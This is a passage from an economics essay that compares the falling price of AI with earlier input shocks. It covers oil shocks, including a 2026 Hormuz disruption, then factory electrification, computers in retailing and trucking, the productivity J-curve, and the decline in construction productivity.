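Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether rises in the oil price do more harm than falls do good. James Hamilton showed in 1983 that large rises had come before all but one of America's post-war recessions. The drop in prices in 1986 brought no comparable boom, and in 1989 Knut Mork argued that rises and falls have different effects on output. Hamilton later came to a similar view and proposed measuring an oil shock by how far the price rises above its recent peak, so price falls count as zero.

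Kilian and Vigfusson (2011), in *Are the responses of the U.S. economy asymmetric in energy price increases*, objected that a common type of model built on such measures gives invalid estimates. A model that sets every price fall to zero assumes that falls don't matter, so it cannot test whether they do. Using a method that allowed for either answer, they found that rises and falls had effects of roughly the same size. In *Nonlinearities in the Oil Price-Output Relationship* (2011), they added that much of the research cited in favour of asymmetry had never tested for it directly. Edelstein and Kilian point out two problems with the evidence from 1986. A tax reform that year also affected business investment, and the oil industry's own cuts make total investment a misleading guide to how other firms responded.

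These objections and the experience of 2014–16, when buyers did spend more, weaken the claim that price falls have no effect. They do not refute Baqaee and Farhi's arithmetic. In the table, the effects of doubling and halving productivity differ in size by at most one percentage point, a gap that would be hard to detect among the other causes of booms and recessions. The asymmetry becomes large only when the change is very large. The history of oil offers few changes of that size, but a 300-fold fall in the price of AI is one, and it is in the direction where the effect is damped.

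### The price rise of 2026

The war between the United States and Iran began in late February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers. *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks*, by Kilian, Plante and Richter, puts the loss at 15% of world oil supplies, more than twice the peak loss of 1973. But the price shock was 33% by Hamilton's measure, about half the size of either shock in the 1970s, according to the Boston Fed's *Reassessing the U.S. Economy’s Vulnerability to Oil Shocks*. Tanker traffic had largely recovered by mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Oil edges up as Hormuz tanker incidents highlight shipping risks* (2026). Brent crude, the international benchmark, still closed at $94.79 a barrel on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026), compared with an average of $69 in 2025.

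Airlines have had to pay for scarce refining capacity as well as more expensive crude oil. In June, IATA forecast that crude would cost 37% more in 2026 than in 2025, and jet fuel almost 70% more. Because airlines had hedged about a third of their fuel, they would pay nearly 40% more for the same quantity, and fuel would rise to 31.4% of their costs. IATA expected their total costs to grow by about $128 billion and their revenue by $100 billion, so customers would cover a little over three quarters of the increase, mostly through higher fares, and airlines would absorb the rest. Their profits would fall by about half, from $45 billion to $23 billion.

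In plastics, the effect of higher oil prices depended on the raw material. Semafor's *Iran war boosts US plastics* (2026) reported in April that Asian and European producers that use oil cut their output, while American producers with cheap natural gas expanded production and raised prices sharply. According to To Vima, European producers had difficulty passing on their higher costs, and some American producers made "super-normal" profits. The rise in oil prices thus increased some plastics makers' profits because it hurt their competitors more.

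Companies that buy plastic, by contrast, faced higher prices and shortages. A packaging executive told Supply Chain Dive that resin prices had risen by 115%. Amcor, a large packaging company, said it could pass higher costs on to customers under contract, who make up roughly 70% of its business. Some buyers could not get plastic at any price they were willing to pay. According to Fortune (2026), the Malaysian dairy company Farm Fresh said its milk was missing from supermarkets because of a shortage of bottle resin. Resin is surely a small part of the cost of milk, but the container is a weak link because the dairy cannot sell milk without it.

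The rise in oil prices affects hairdressers and other local services mainly through their customers' budgets, which it has hurt less in the United States than past shocks did. Inflation rose from 2.9% in February to 3.8% in April, but in June the Reuters journalist Howard Schneider found little apparent damage to the US economic outlook. Boston Fed economists estimate that a shock of this size was associated with a fall of about 1.8 percentage points in employment growth over the following year in the 1970s, and that the effect today is close to zero.

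Kilian and colleagues used a model of the world economy to explain the change. They calculate that losing 15% of world oil supplies reduces American growth by 0.3 percentage points today, but would have reduced it by 5.6 points in 1980. These are annual rates, so a single quarter at 5.6 points less growth would leave output about 1.4% lower. Americans spent almost 8% of GDP on oil in 1980 and 3% in 2024. The United States also used to import much of its oil and is now a small net exporter.

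In the model, the loss is large only when the United States both spends heavily on oil and depends on imports. If the country spent as much on oil as in 1980 but still exported it, the loss would be 0.7 points. If it depended on imports as in 1980 but spent as little as today, the loss would be 1.3 points. With both at their 1980 values, the loss is 5.1 points. Heavy spending does less damage when the money stays in the country because it becomes income for other Americans, although not in the same place. From past shocks, the Boston Fed's economists estimate that a 33% shock raises employment growth in Texas by 1.7 percentage points relative to an average state and lowers it in Massachusetts by 0.4.

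### How software differs from oil

Some of the differences between oil and software make the comparison too generous to software, and others make it too harsh.

The comparison with oil overstates how quickly cheaper software would benefit physical sectors. These sectors already own aircraft, trucks and tractors that run on oil, so when fuel becomes cheaper, a haulier saves money on the next tank without retraining anyone or buying a new machine. Cheaper software saves the haulier money only on the software it already has. Larger gains come only after someone reorganises the work or builds a truck that can use the software.

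The comparison with oil also overstates how much software can cut costs in physical sectors. Airlines spend about a quarter of their costs on fuel, but probably few airlines, farms or builders spend close to that share on software. Oil powers the machines that move materials, while software only controls them, so builders with better planning software still have to pay for a crane and its operator.

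The oil shocks that people remember, and that make the comparison dramatic, were shortages, whereas the argument about software concerns an input becoming cheap and abundant. If software and other inputs are complements, the 1970s are a better guide to what an economy would lose without software than to what it would gain from more of it.

In other respects software should do better than oil. Burning oil uses it up, so more has to be extracted, and a war or a cartel can reverse a fall in price. A firm can run the same program repeatedly without using it up. AI models do need electricity and chips for each answer, but once someone discovers a cheaper way to produce those answers, that knowledge survives a disruption in supply. A lasting fall in price also gives firms more reason to rebuild their operations around the input than a fall that may last only two years.

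Cheap oil also makes its producers poorer. Part of what American drivers saved after 2014 came out of the incomes of American oil companies, their workers and their suppliers, and the country as a whole gained little. When software becomes cheaper because it takes less labour and computing to produce, society saves those resources, and buyers can gain without anybody else losing an equal amount. But if AI companies cut prices only because competition forces them to accept lower profits, buyers gain at the shareholders' expense, as with oil.

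A more important difference is that oil powers machines but does not take over mental tasks. A haulier with free diesel still pays a dispatcher, a bookkeeper and a driver, whereas an AI model may do some of the dispatcher's and bookkeeper's work. The comparison with oil leaves this out, even though Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a far larger gain from free cognitive work than from free software.

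Unlike oil, AI can also be used to improve itself. Programmers use it to write software, including the software behind later AI models, and scientists and engineers use it in their research. A barrel of oil contains about as much energy as it did in 1973, and cheap oil does little to help people invent a better fuel. If AI speeds up invention, it can raise growth for many years, while a fall in the oil price raises output once. Physical sectors would benefit from better machines and materials, which people would still have to test, manufacture and install. Hairdressers have less to gain from new machines as long as their customers want a person to cut their hair, so cheap AI may affect them mostly as cheap oil did, by changing what their customers can afford.

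## Electricity in factories, farms and homes

Electricity, like oil, is an input that nearly every business buys but few spend much on. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that energy made up between 0.5% and 3% of production costs in American factories around 1900. Free power would have cut those costs by 3% at most. Yet some factories reported 20 or 30% more output from the same workers, machinery and floor space after they put an electric motor on each machine. Output rose because the motors let them reorganise the work, which is the fourth step of the cheap-input argument.

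### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

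Electric motors entered American factories in about 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. During the 1890s some owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically reduced coal use by 20 to 25%. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine and no shafts. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War.

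Once the shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had blocked them, and workers could take portable tools to a large workpiece. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. Steam-powered factories had stood several floors high around their engine, according to History News Network, but a factory with unit drive could spread over a single storey. Its roof could also be lighter because it no longer held up the shafting.

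These changes reduced a larger expense than power. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Suppose materials are half of a factory's costs, and the other half pays for workers, machines, the building and power. If a better layout lets the factory produce 25% more without spending more on that second half, the cost of each product falls by 10%. That is over three times the most that free power could have saved.

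The reported gains of 20 to 30% come from a summary that the engineer F. B. Crocker gave to a technical society in 1901. Manufacturers pleased with their motors were probably more likely to report results, so the average gain was probably smaller.

### Why the gains took forty years

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but by 1900 there was little sign that it had made American business more efficient. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers, too, had so far done little for productivity. He argued that the large gains from electricity came only after firms redesigned their factories around it.

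The table, based on Devine's figures for American manufacturing, shows how late the gains came.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Output per hour (1899 = 100) | 100 | 114 | 128 | 220 |
| Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) | 100 | 85 | 70 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the 1910s and by 72% in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose by half in ten years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the change to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which needed less capital as well as less labour.

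Devine's history suggests several reasons for the delay. Few owners wanted to scrap a steam engine that still worked, so unit drive spread largely through new factories. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to work with motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Most factories with motors had to generate their own electricity until power companies grew large enough to supply them, which happened mainly between 1909 and 1919. Manufacturers also needed to know how to use motors, and in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to factories and do the engineering for free.

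National figures can't show how much of the surge was due to electricity, because other things also changed in the 1920s. Two studies examine which factories gained and when.

### Which manufacturers gained

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used census data on about 140 industries in the counties of large American cities from 1890 to 1940. Electricity was cheapest near hydroelectric plants, because sending it long distances was expensive or impossible. It mattered most to industries that used a lot of power, such as flour milling and steelmaking. They therefore compared how the productivity gap between these industries and others changed in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. This comparison removes the influence of anything that helped all industries in a county, or one industry everywhere.

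By 1900, being near a power plant had raised output per worker in industries that used a lot of power by 4% relative to industries that used little. By 1920 the difference was about 11%, where it stayed until 1940. There had been no such difference before electricity arrived. When the same researchers compared industries without regard to location, they found no clear gain until 1930, much as David had. They conclude that the gains were delayed mainly because most places lacked cheap electricity, rather than because factories took decades to reorganise. Factories near power plants reorganised within about ten years, ending up with more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a larger share of less skilled production workers.

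The early date is the least certain part of this finding. The researchers took the hydroelectric plants' locations from a 1912 map, and motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899. When they counted only plants that existed in 1900, the results were much noisier, though a gain still appeared by 1920.

The gains also differed by firm size. Where the average firm had been large in 1890, output per worker rose quickly but employment grew little. Where firms had been small, output and employment both grew, but output per worker did not clearly rise until 1940. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition and kept the savings as profit instead of cutting prices. If so, part of the measured productivity gain may reflect wider profit margins rather than more goods made per hour, because the study measures output in dollars.

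Damron followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%, relative to mills that did not. Damron compared each mill with its own past, so lasting differences in management do not explain the result, but a mill might have improved its management when it bought motors. Electrified mills also installed more spindles and horsepower per worker, which explains little of the gain. They did not run more night shifts, and Damron found no sign that they made better cloth. The most likely explanation is that they organized the work better.

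Mills that ran entirely on electricity were more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water power. In other industries, electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker than the rest, but the gain was smaller when Damron followed the same factories over time. Both results fit David's view that the full benefit required a thorough redesign or a new building. Other results support Fiszbein and colleagues' emphasis on access. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify. Corporations were also more likely to do so, mainly because they had more capital. A factory needed both affordable power and a new layout, and much of North Carolina lacked affordable power.

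The evidence on which workers benefited is mixed. In the cotton mills, the highest wages rose by about 4.5% for men and 3.5% for women, while the lowest wages did not change. Damron thinks electricity may have replaced unskilled workers who carried materials. Fiszbein and colleagues found instead that factories employed relatively more unskilled workers and fewer craftsmen.

### How much electricity added to the whole economy

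The economist Robert Gordon attributes the rapid growth of the mid-twentieth century to four groups of "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and drugs, and new forms of communication and entertainment. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, tested this by estimating total factor productivity (TFP) growth in 38 American industries from 1899 to 1941. They found that the industries behind the great inventions produced about 38% of TFP growth in the private economy. This figure includes all of wholesale and retail trade, on the grounds that shops benefited from cars and trucks. Excluding trade lowers the figure to 21%.

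They estimate that electricity added 0.23 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the 1920s, or 14% of the total. Less than a third of that came from the electrical industries' own productivity gains. The rest was the estimated gain in factories that installed motors, so most of the effect came from using electricity rather than from supplying it more cheaply. They based the estimate for factories on a statistical link between the growth of motors and faster TFP growth across manufacturing industries, and they warn that economists have no agreed method for measuring such spillovers. Damron cites other estimates, in which electricity accounts for between a quarter and a half of TFP growth in manufacturing during the decade.

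With spillovers, the four groups together account for about half of the growth in the 1920s. That is a large share, although Bakker and colleagues maintain that the great inventions did not dominate. Their claim is stronger for electricity alone, since even in its best decade at least five sixths of TFP growth came from other sources.

Only 10% of American farms had electricity by 1930, yet farming made the third-largest contribution to TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Farms benefited from tractors, pesticides and animal medicines. Electricity also helped many farms indirectly, because factories used huge amounts of it to make artificial fertiliser.

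### Shops, laundries and housework

Wholesale and retail trade contributed more to TFP growth than any other industry, mainly because it was so large. Its own TFP growth ranked 24th out of 38 industries. Bakker and colleagues attribute its improvement to better transport and communications and to larger stores, but they do not isolate the effect of electricity. They could not find the data to estimate productivity in health care, hotels or restaurants, so their figures cannot show whether electricity helped those industries.

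Electricity moved some people-centred work into the home. In her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan describes how families that had sent their washing to a commercial laundry, or paid a laundress, began to do it at home once they owned a washing machine. The machine replaced a paid service with a product and some unpaid labour, much as recordings replaced some live performances.

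It is less clear that appliances saved time. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* reports that American housewives worked 50 to 60 hours a week in the early twentieth century, and about as long in 1960, 1970 and 1980. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, combined old time diaries with modern surveys and found that women of prime working age spent about six hours a week less on work in the home in 1965 than in 1900. Their weekly hours fell by another 12 between 1965 and 2005, long after most homes had electricity. Men's weekly hours rose by 13 over the century. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, a summary of Ramey's research, adds that electricity, running water and washing machines probably made housework less gruelling and let households get more of it done.

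Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, reject the claim that housework hours did not fall, using the original diaries that farm women and other homemakers kept for the government in the 1920s and 1930s. Much of the dispute is about what counts as housework. Daminger points out in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that time spent on cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly fell. But Ramey also counts shopping, managing money and caring for children and elderly relatives, and by that definition the average person's hours rose by about two a week over the century. Appliances saved time on the tasks they could do, and people spent much of that time on tasks that still needed a person.

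Productivity statistics leave out household gains such as cleaner clothes and less backache, because GDP does not count unpaid housework.

Electricity does even less for households that cannot afford appliances. In an experiment in rural Kenya, the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered subsidised grid connections to randomly chosen groups of households. Those that accepted were poor, had few appliances and used very little electricity. Over the next couple of years, the researchers found no meaningful improvement in their incomes, health or schooling. The experiment shows that a connection alone may change little, though it did not test what a reliable supply would do for a factory.

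### A motor moves things and a program does not

Electricity could transform physical sectors directly because an electric motor can lift a steel beam, drill a hole or spin cotton. Software only controls the machines that do such work, which is why Jones expects AI to need robots before it can take over physical work.

The difference between electricity and software is smaller than it first appears. Most factory motors replaced the steam or water power that already drove the looms and lathes. Electric motors replaced human muscle mainly in carrying materials between machines. When electricity arrived, factories were therefore already full of machines it could drive. Software has a similar advantage in a modern factory or warehouse, but much less of one on a building site where people still do most of the work with hand tools.

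Software is also much easier to deliver than electricity was. A mill 100 km from a hydroelectric plant might have had to wait years for a power line, while a firm with an internet connection can use a new program on the day it comes out. If poor access caused most of the delay in electricity's productivity gains, as Fiszbein and colleagues argue, software should raise productivity sooner. But if the delay came from redesigning the factory, as David argues, faster delivery will not help much, because firms will still have to reorganise their work.

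## Computers in shops, warehouses and trucks

Computers spread through American offices, banks and factories for decades without any visible effect on economic growth. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *Investing in Information Technology* (Stiroh, 2001) reports that output per hour grew by 2.9% a year between 1959 and 1973, but at only half that rate from 1973 to 1995. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox, and David wrote his history of factory electrification to try to explain it.

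Productivity growth then doubled, to 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2000. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) reports that it rose further for several years after the technology boom collapsed and firms cut their spending on computers, though many analysts expected it to slow. Growth fell back from about 2004 and averaged about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, close to the rate before the surge. Computing power became cheaper throughout these decades, so its falling price cannot by itself explain why growth rose when it did or why it fell back.

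### Which industries sped up

Stiroh compared 57 American industries, two of which made computers and other electronics. He grouped the other 55 by the share of their equipment and buildings that consisted of information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment. Growth may lead industries to buy more computers, so he used each industry's IT share in 1995, before the surge. The table gives averages weighted by employment.

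| | Industries | Growth in output per worker, 1987–95 | Growth in output per worker, 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of IT | 2 | 8.2% a year | 11.9% a year |
| Heavy users of IT | 26 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Other industries | 29 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Productivity growth rose by 1.4 percentage points in the industries that used IT heavily and hardly at all in the others. Stiroh warns that the strong economy of the late 1990s may explain some of the difference. Firms that bought computers also tended to reorganise and retrain their staff, so he treats the IT share as an indicator of all these changes combined. Some physical sectors had little IT. In 1999 it made up 21% of the capital in wholesale trade but less than 1% in agriculture, one of only two broad sectors where productivity growth slowed after 1995.

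McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001) is less favourable to computers. It attributes nearly all of the acceleration in productivity to six sectors: retailing, wholesaling, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. The rest of the economy accounted for 62% of the increase in IT use, yet its productivity gains and losses cancelled out. Hotels built central reservation systems, which help guests find rooms but don't reduce the work of cleaning them. Retail banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee in five years. Productivity growth slowed in both industries.

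The two studies are compatible. Stiroh compared average growth rates, while McKinsey added up each sector's contribution to the national total, which tends to be greatest for large sectors such as retailing. A few heavy users that did very well could produce both results. Stiroh's figures suggest that the gains were uneven, since the average industry sped up by 1.1 points but the median industry by only 0.6. Growth also remained concentrated after the boom, as McKinsey Global Institute later found that seven sectors had produced 85% of productivity growth between 1998 and 2003.

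Triplett and Bosworth (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, wrote that "Baumol's Disease" had been cured. After 1995, labour productivity growth had risen in 15 of the 22 service industries with long enough records, and services as a group were improving as fast as the whole economy. But their definition of "services" covers almost everything except farming, mining, construction and manufacturing, so it includes shops and stockbrokers. Leaving out the brokers alone reduces the average acceleration from 1.4 percentage points to 0.8. The paper excluded social services because of data problems. Its result disproves the idea that services as a whole must stagnate, but it does not show that people-centred work had begun to improve quickly.

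It also attributes a modest part of the acceleration to computers. Extra IT equipment explains 0.2 of the 1.4 points, and TFP growth explains 0.9. Triplett and Bosworth argue that IT had already been helping these industries before 1995, so its contribution did not rise much. That complicates Solow's remark, because some gains from computers may have existed all along while other things held productivity back.

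### Barcode scanners

The first supermarket scanner went into use in 1974, at a Marsh store in Ohio. Scanners meant that cashiers no longer had to type in prices and, where the law allowed, that other staff no longer had to stick a price on every tin. In a 2012 paper, the economist Emek Basker matched records of early scanner installations with census data on individual stores. She estimated that a scanner raised a store's labour productivity by about 4.5% on average in the first few years. Stores that sold more packaged goods gained more, because a scanner is useful only if manufacturers print barcodes on their products.

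A 4.5% gain in labour productivity lowers prices by much less than 4.5%. Suppose wages make up 10% of a supermarket's costs, and the goods it sells make up most of the rest. The store then needs about 4.3% less labour for the same sales, which cuts its total costs by about 0.43%, or 43 cents on a $100 basket, before counting the cost of the scanner. The cashier still has to move every item across the counter, and someone still has to unload the deliveries and fill the shelves.

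Scanners also recorded what each store had sold, and this information became more useful once retailers reorganised their deliveries around it. A shop that sells 70 boxes of cereal a week and receives one delivery a week holds 35 boxes on average. If it knows its sales each evening and receives ten boxes a day, it holds about five, plus a reserve. With daily deliveries, it needs less storage space and ties up less money in stock, but its staff still handle all 70 boxes.

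Walmart combined such methods with very large stores and bulk purchasing. McKinsey found that in 1987 it was 40% more productive than its competitors but had only 9% of the market for general merchandise. By the mid-1990s it was 48% more productive and had 27% of the market. Its competitors copied its large stores, wireless scanners and electronic links with suppliers, and raised their productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999. Most of this technology was not new, so the timing of the surge in retail productivity was due more to competition than to a fall in the price of computers. Online shopping contributed almost nothing, because it accounted for 0.9% of retail sales in 2000.

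McKinsey attributes almost half of the acceleration in productivity growth at general merchandise stores to customers choosing more expensive goods. A shop assistant who sells a $40 shirt in the time it used to take to sell a $20 one is more productive in the statistics, even if her work hasn't changed.

Warehouses could also automate some of the handling. Drug wholesalers stocked tens of thousands of different items, and when large retailers pressed them to cut prices, they introduced barcodes, stock-tracking software and machines that picked items off the shelves. The software controlled which items the machines picked, but without the machines it could have saved only the time workers spent searching and counting.

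The effects of computers and reorganisation are hard to separate in these histories. Fernald and Ramnath (2004) found that TFP growth rose substantially in wholesale and retail trade, and they described many organisational changes that depended on new information technology, but their evidence for those changes was anecdotal. In 2017, Basker and Simcoe noted that there was still little or no large-sample evidence on how much scanning and automated stock control had contributed to the retail boom.

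### On-board computers in trucks

Trucking offers cleaner evidence. A truck earns money only while it carries a load, and a dispatcher assigns the loads. In the 1980s, a driver far from base would stop every three or four hours to phone in. If a nearby factory needed goods delivered between calls, the dispatcher might not know that the truck was about to be empty, and the driver might go home without a load.

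Trucking companies began using two kinds of on-board computer in the late 1980s. A trip recorder stored the truck's speed and stops, and the company read the data after the driver returned. More advanced systems also reported the truck's location, often by satellite, and let the dispatcher send messages to the driver. Both kinds helped companies monitor their drivers and maintain their engines, but only the advanced systems helped dispatchers reassign trucks already on the road. Hubbard (2003) compared the two in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* to find out whether better information for dispatchers made a difference.

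He used census surveys of tens of thousands of heavy trucks from 1992 and 1997. Companies might put computers in the trucks they already planned to use most, so he estimated each truck's loaded miles during its time away from base. He also adjusted for trailer type, usual trip distance and the kind of company that ran the truck. In 1997, trucks with advanced systems drove about 13% more loaded miles than trucks without computers. Trip recorders had no clear effect, which suggests the gain came from better dispatching rather than closer supervision of drivers.

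For a truck with an advanced system, the 13% gain meant about one extra medium-distance load a week, or five fewer hours of empty or idle time in a 40-hour week. The most popular system cost $100 a month, less than 1% of the cost of running a truck. If a truck's other costs stayed the same, the cost of each loaded mile would fall by about 10%, though a truck that spends less time idle also burns more fuel. Using the computers well was worth many times what they cost, as it was with motors in factories.

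The gain for the whole industry was much smaller because only about a quarter of trucks had the advanced systems. Loaded miles across all trucks rose by 3.3%, which Hubbard valued at about $16 billion a year. Long-distance trucks with ordinary box trailers accounted for nearly three quarters of this benefit, although those with the systems made up only about 15% of the fleet. Tracking a truck's location helps little if it travels between the same two factories every day.

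Hubbard observed different trucks in each survey, so he could not follow a truck before and after its owner installed a computer. Companies that were already good at finding loads might have bought more of the systems. If so, their trucks should also have done better in 1992, but Hubbard found no gain that year. He suggests that the benefits took several years to appear because dispatchers first used the systems in place of telephone calls. They later learned to plan with the information, helped by software that showed trucks on a map.

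On-board computers helped truck drivers but did not replace them. Between 1992 and 1997, the number of truck drivers in the United States grew by 27% and the number of heavy trucks by 26%, so a typical truck still needed a driver. The gain from better matching of trucks to loads is also limited, because it can only come from trucks that are idle or not full. In 1997, owners reported that their trucks already carried a load on 90% of the miles they drove, though they probably left out some empty trips.

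The gain can be much larger when the product itself is information, as in stockbroking. According to McKinsey, after customers began to trade online, the same number of front-line employees could handle ten times as many trades. Trading a share requires no physical handling. In shops and trucking, computers reduced waiting, searching and unnecessary stock, but most of the work of moving goods remained.

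### Factories that bought the most computers

Manufacturing provides the strongest evidence against a broad computer revolution. In *Return of the Solow Paradox*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) followed 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 and ranked them by the share of their investment that went to computers. The heaviest investors appeared to do much better than the rest, almost entirely because they included the industries that made computers. Among the other 359 industries, heavy users gained at most a few percentage points on the rest in the late 1990s. They lost this lead after 2001 and made no net gain over the whole period.

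Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a measure based on 17 advanced production technologies, such as computer-controlled machine tools and robots. Industries that used more of these raised output per worker faster in the 1980s and 1990s, but again not after 1999. Their output fell relative to other industries in the 1990s, and output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster. If computers were making these factories cheaper to run, one would expect the factories to lower their prices and sell more.

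This comparison would miss any benefit that computers brought to all manufacturers equally. It also doesn't rule out other reasons for falling output, such as competition from imports. And it covers only manufacturing, whereas Triplett and Bosworth calculate that service industries accounted for 80% of IT's contribution to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2001. Still, factories had plenty of machines for computers to control, so they should have been among the easier physical workplaces to improve with software.

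### The productivity J-curve

In a 2021 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation for such delays. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to spend a lot of time retraining staff, setting up new procedures and tidying its data. Statisticians record the wages paid for this work but do not count most of the results as investment, so measured productivity first falls and later rises, in a J-shaped curve.

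Suppose 100 people at a warehouse ship 1,000 crates a day. For a year, ten of them set up a new stock system, and shipments fall to 900 a day. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable. When they return to shipping, the new system lets the 100 workers ship 1,150 crates a day. Productivity appears to jump by 28% in a year, but the true gain is 15%, and the firm gave up 100 crates a day for a year to get it. The statistics understate productivity growth at first and then overstate it.

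Some evidence from the computer age fits this account. In *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* (2007), Susanto Basu and John Fernald argued that IT investment should go with lower TFP growth at the time and higher growth much later, and American industry data were consistent with this. When Oliner and colleagues added an estimate of unmeasured investment to the national figures, productivity growth was higher than in the official statistics from 1995 to 2000 and lower after 2000. We would expect this pattern if firms were building new systems in the first period and benefiting from them in the second.

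But a delay alone is weak evidence for a J-curve. Truckers also waited years for their gains, and Hubbard found that their systems were cheap and required little retraining, so the delay probably came from slow learning rather than heavy hidden investment. Cost cutting is another possible explanation for the gains after 2000. Oliner and colleagues found that industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to raise productivity most in the following years. They found no link in those years between an industry's use of IT and its productivity growth.

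Supporters of the J-curve theory can also explain away any poor productivity figures by saying that they reflect investment that will raise productivity later. Testing the theory requires saying in advance how long the dip should last and where the hidden spending should appear, such as in training hours or consultants' fees. If industries with heavy spending of this kind did not pull ahead of others in productivity within that time, or if the dip were just as large in firms that did not reorganise, the theory would be wrong for that technology.

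The results for manufacturing are mixed evidence for the theory. Computer purchases in 1977 and 1982 predicted productivity growth in the 1990s better than later purchases did, so a lag of ten years or more is plausible. With the same lag, purchases in the late 1980s and early 1990s should have raised productivity in the 2000s, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign of this. Economists now apply the same theory to AI. *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) shows a J-curve with the question "Are we here?" beside it. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reports that San Francisco Fed researchers compared the present with the mid-1990s, when labour productivity sped up before TFP did.

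### Why computers' share of income fell

The share of American business income going to the owners of computer equipment has fallen since 2000 because, as Jones explains, falling prices outweighed the growth in use. The size of the fall gives a rough idea of the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing and everything else. In the standard model, spending on computing relative to other inputs changes in proportion to

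(relative price of computing)^(1 − σ)

Computers' share of income fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, so spending on computers relative to other inputs fell by about 31%. The elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs, σ, was about 0.46 if the relative price of computing halved over that time, and about 0.84 if it fell by 90%. Both values are below one, so computers and other inputs are complements. If σ had been 1.5, a 90% fall in price would have raised computers' share from 4.3% to about 12%.

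These figures are based on a fixed set of uses for computers, but firms kept finding new ones after 2000, such as online shops and navigation apps. New uses raise spending on computing, which hides part of the effect of falling prices. Substitution within any given use, such as dispatching trucks, was therefore probably harder than calculated.

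## Construction

Builders use computers to draw plans, price jobs and order materials, yet official figures show that American construction produced less per worker in 2020 than in 1970. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) puts the fall at about 40%. *Five Decades of Decline* (Yeh, 2025) puts it at more than 30% and reports that productivity in the whole economy doubled over the same period. Until the late 1960s, productivity had grown faster in construction than in the rest of the economy.

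Construction accounts for about 4% of GDP, but its sales, which include the value of materials, equal about 9% of GDP. If output per worker had grown by 1% a year since 1970 instead of falling by 1%, Hulten's formula implies that economy-wide productivity would have grown 0.18 percentage points a year faster (the 2-point difference multiplied by 9%). Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that American workers would now be about 10% more productive.

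A shortage of equipment does not explain the fall, because capital per worker rose slightly faster in construction than elsewhere. Construction has also lagged outside the United States. In 29 countries with comparable data, construction productivity grew by an average of 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% for their economies as a whole.

### Is the fall real?

From 1970 to 2020, the price index that statisticians use to adjust American construction spending for inflation rose by 5.5% a year, while prices in general rose by 3.4%. By these measures, construction became about 2.7 times as expensive relative to everything else over the 50 years. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general price index instead, construction productivity grew nearly as fast as the economy's. The measured decline in construction productivity therefore depends on whether construction prices rose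 as much as their index shows.

Materials prices, pay and profit margins explain little of why construction prices rose faster than other prices. The prices of builders' materials rose about as fast as prices in general, construction pay rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than pay elsewhere, and profit margins hardly widened. So either builders now need more labour and materials for the same building, or buildings have improved and the price index counts some of the improvement as inflation.

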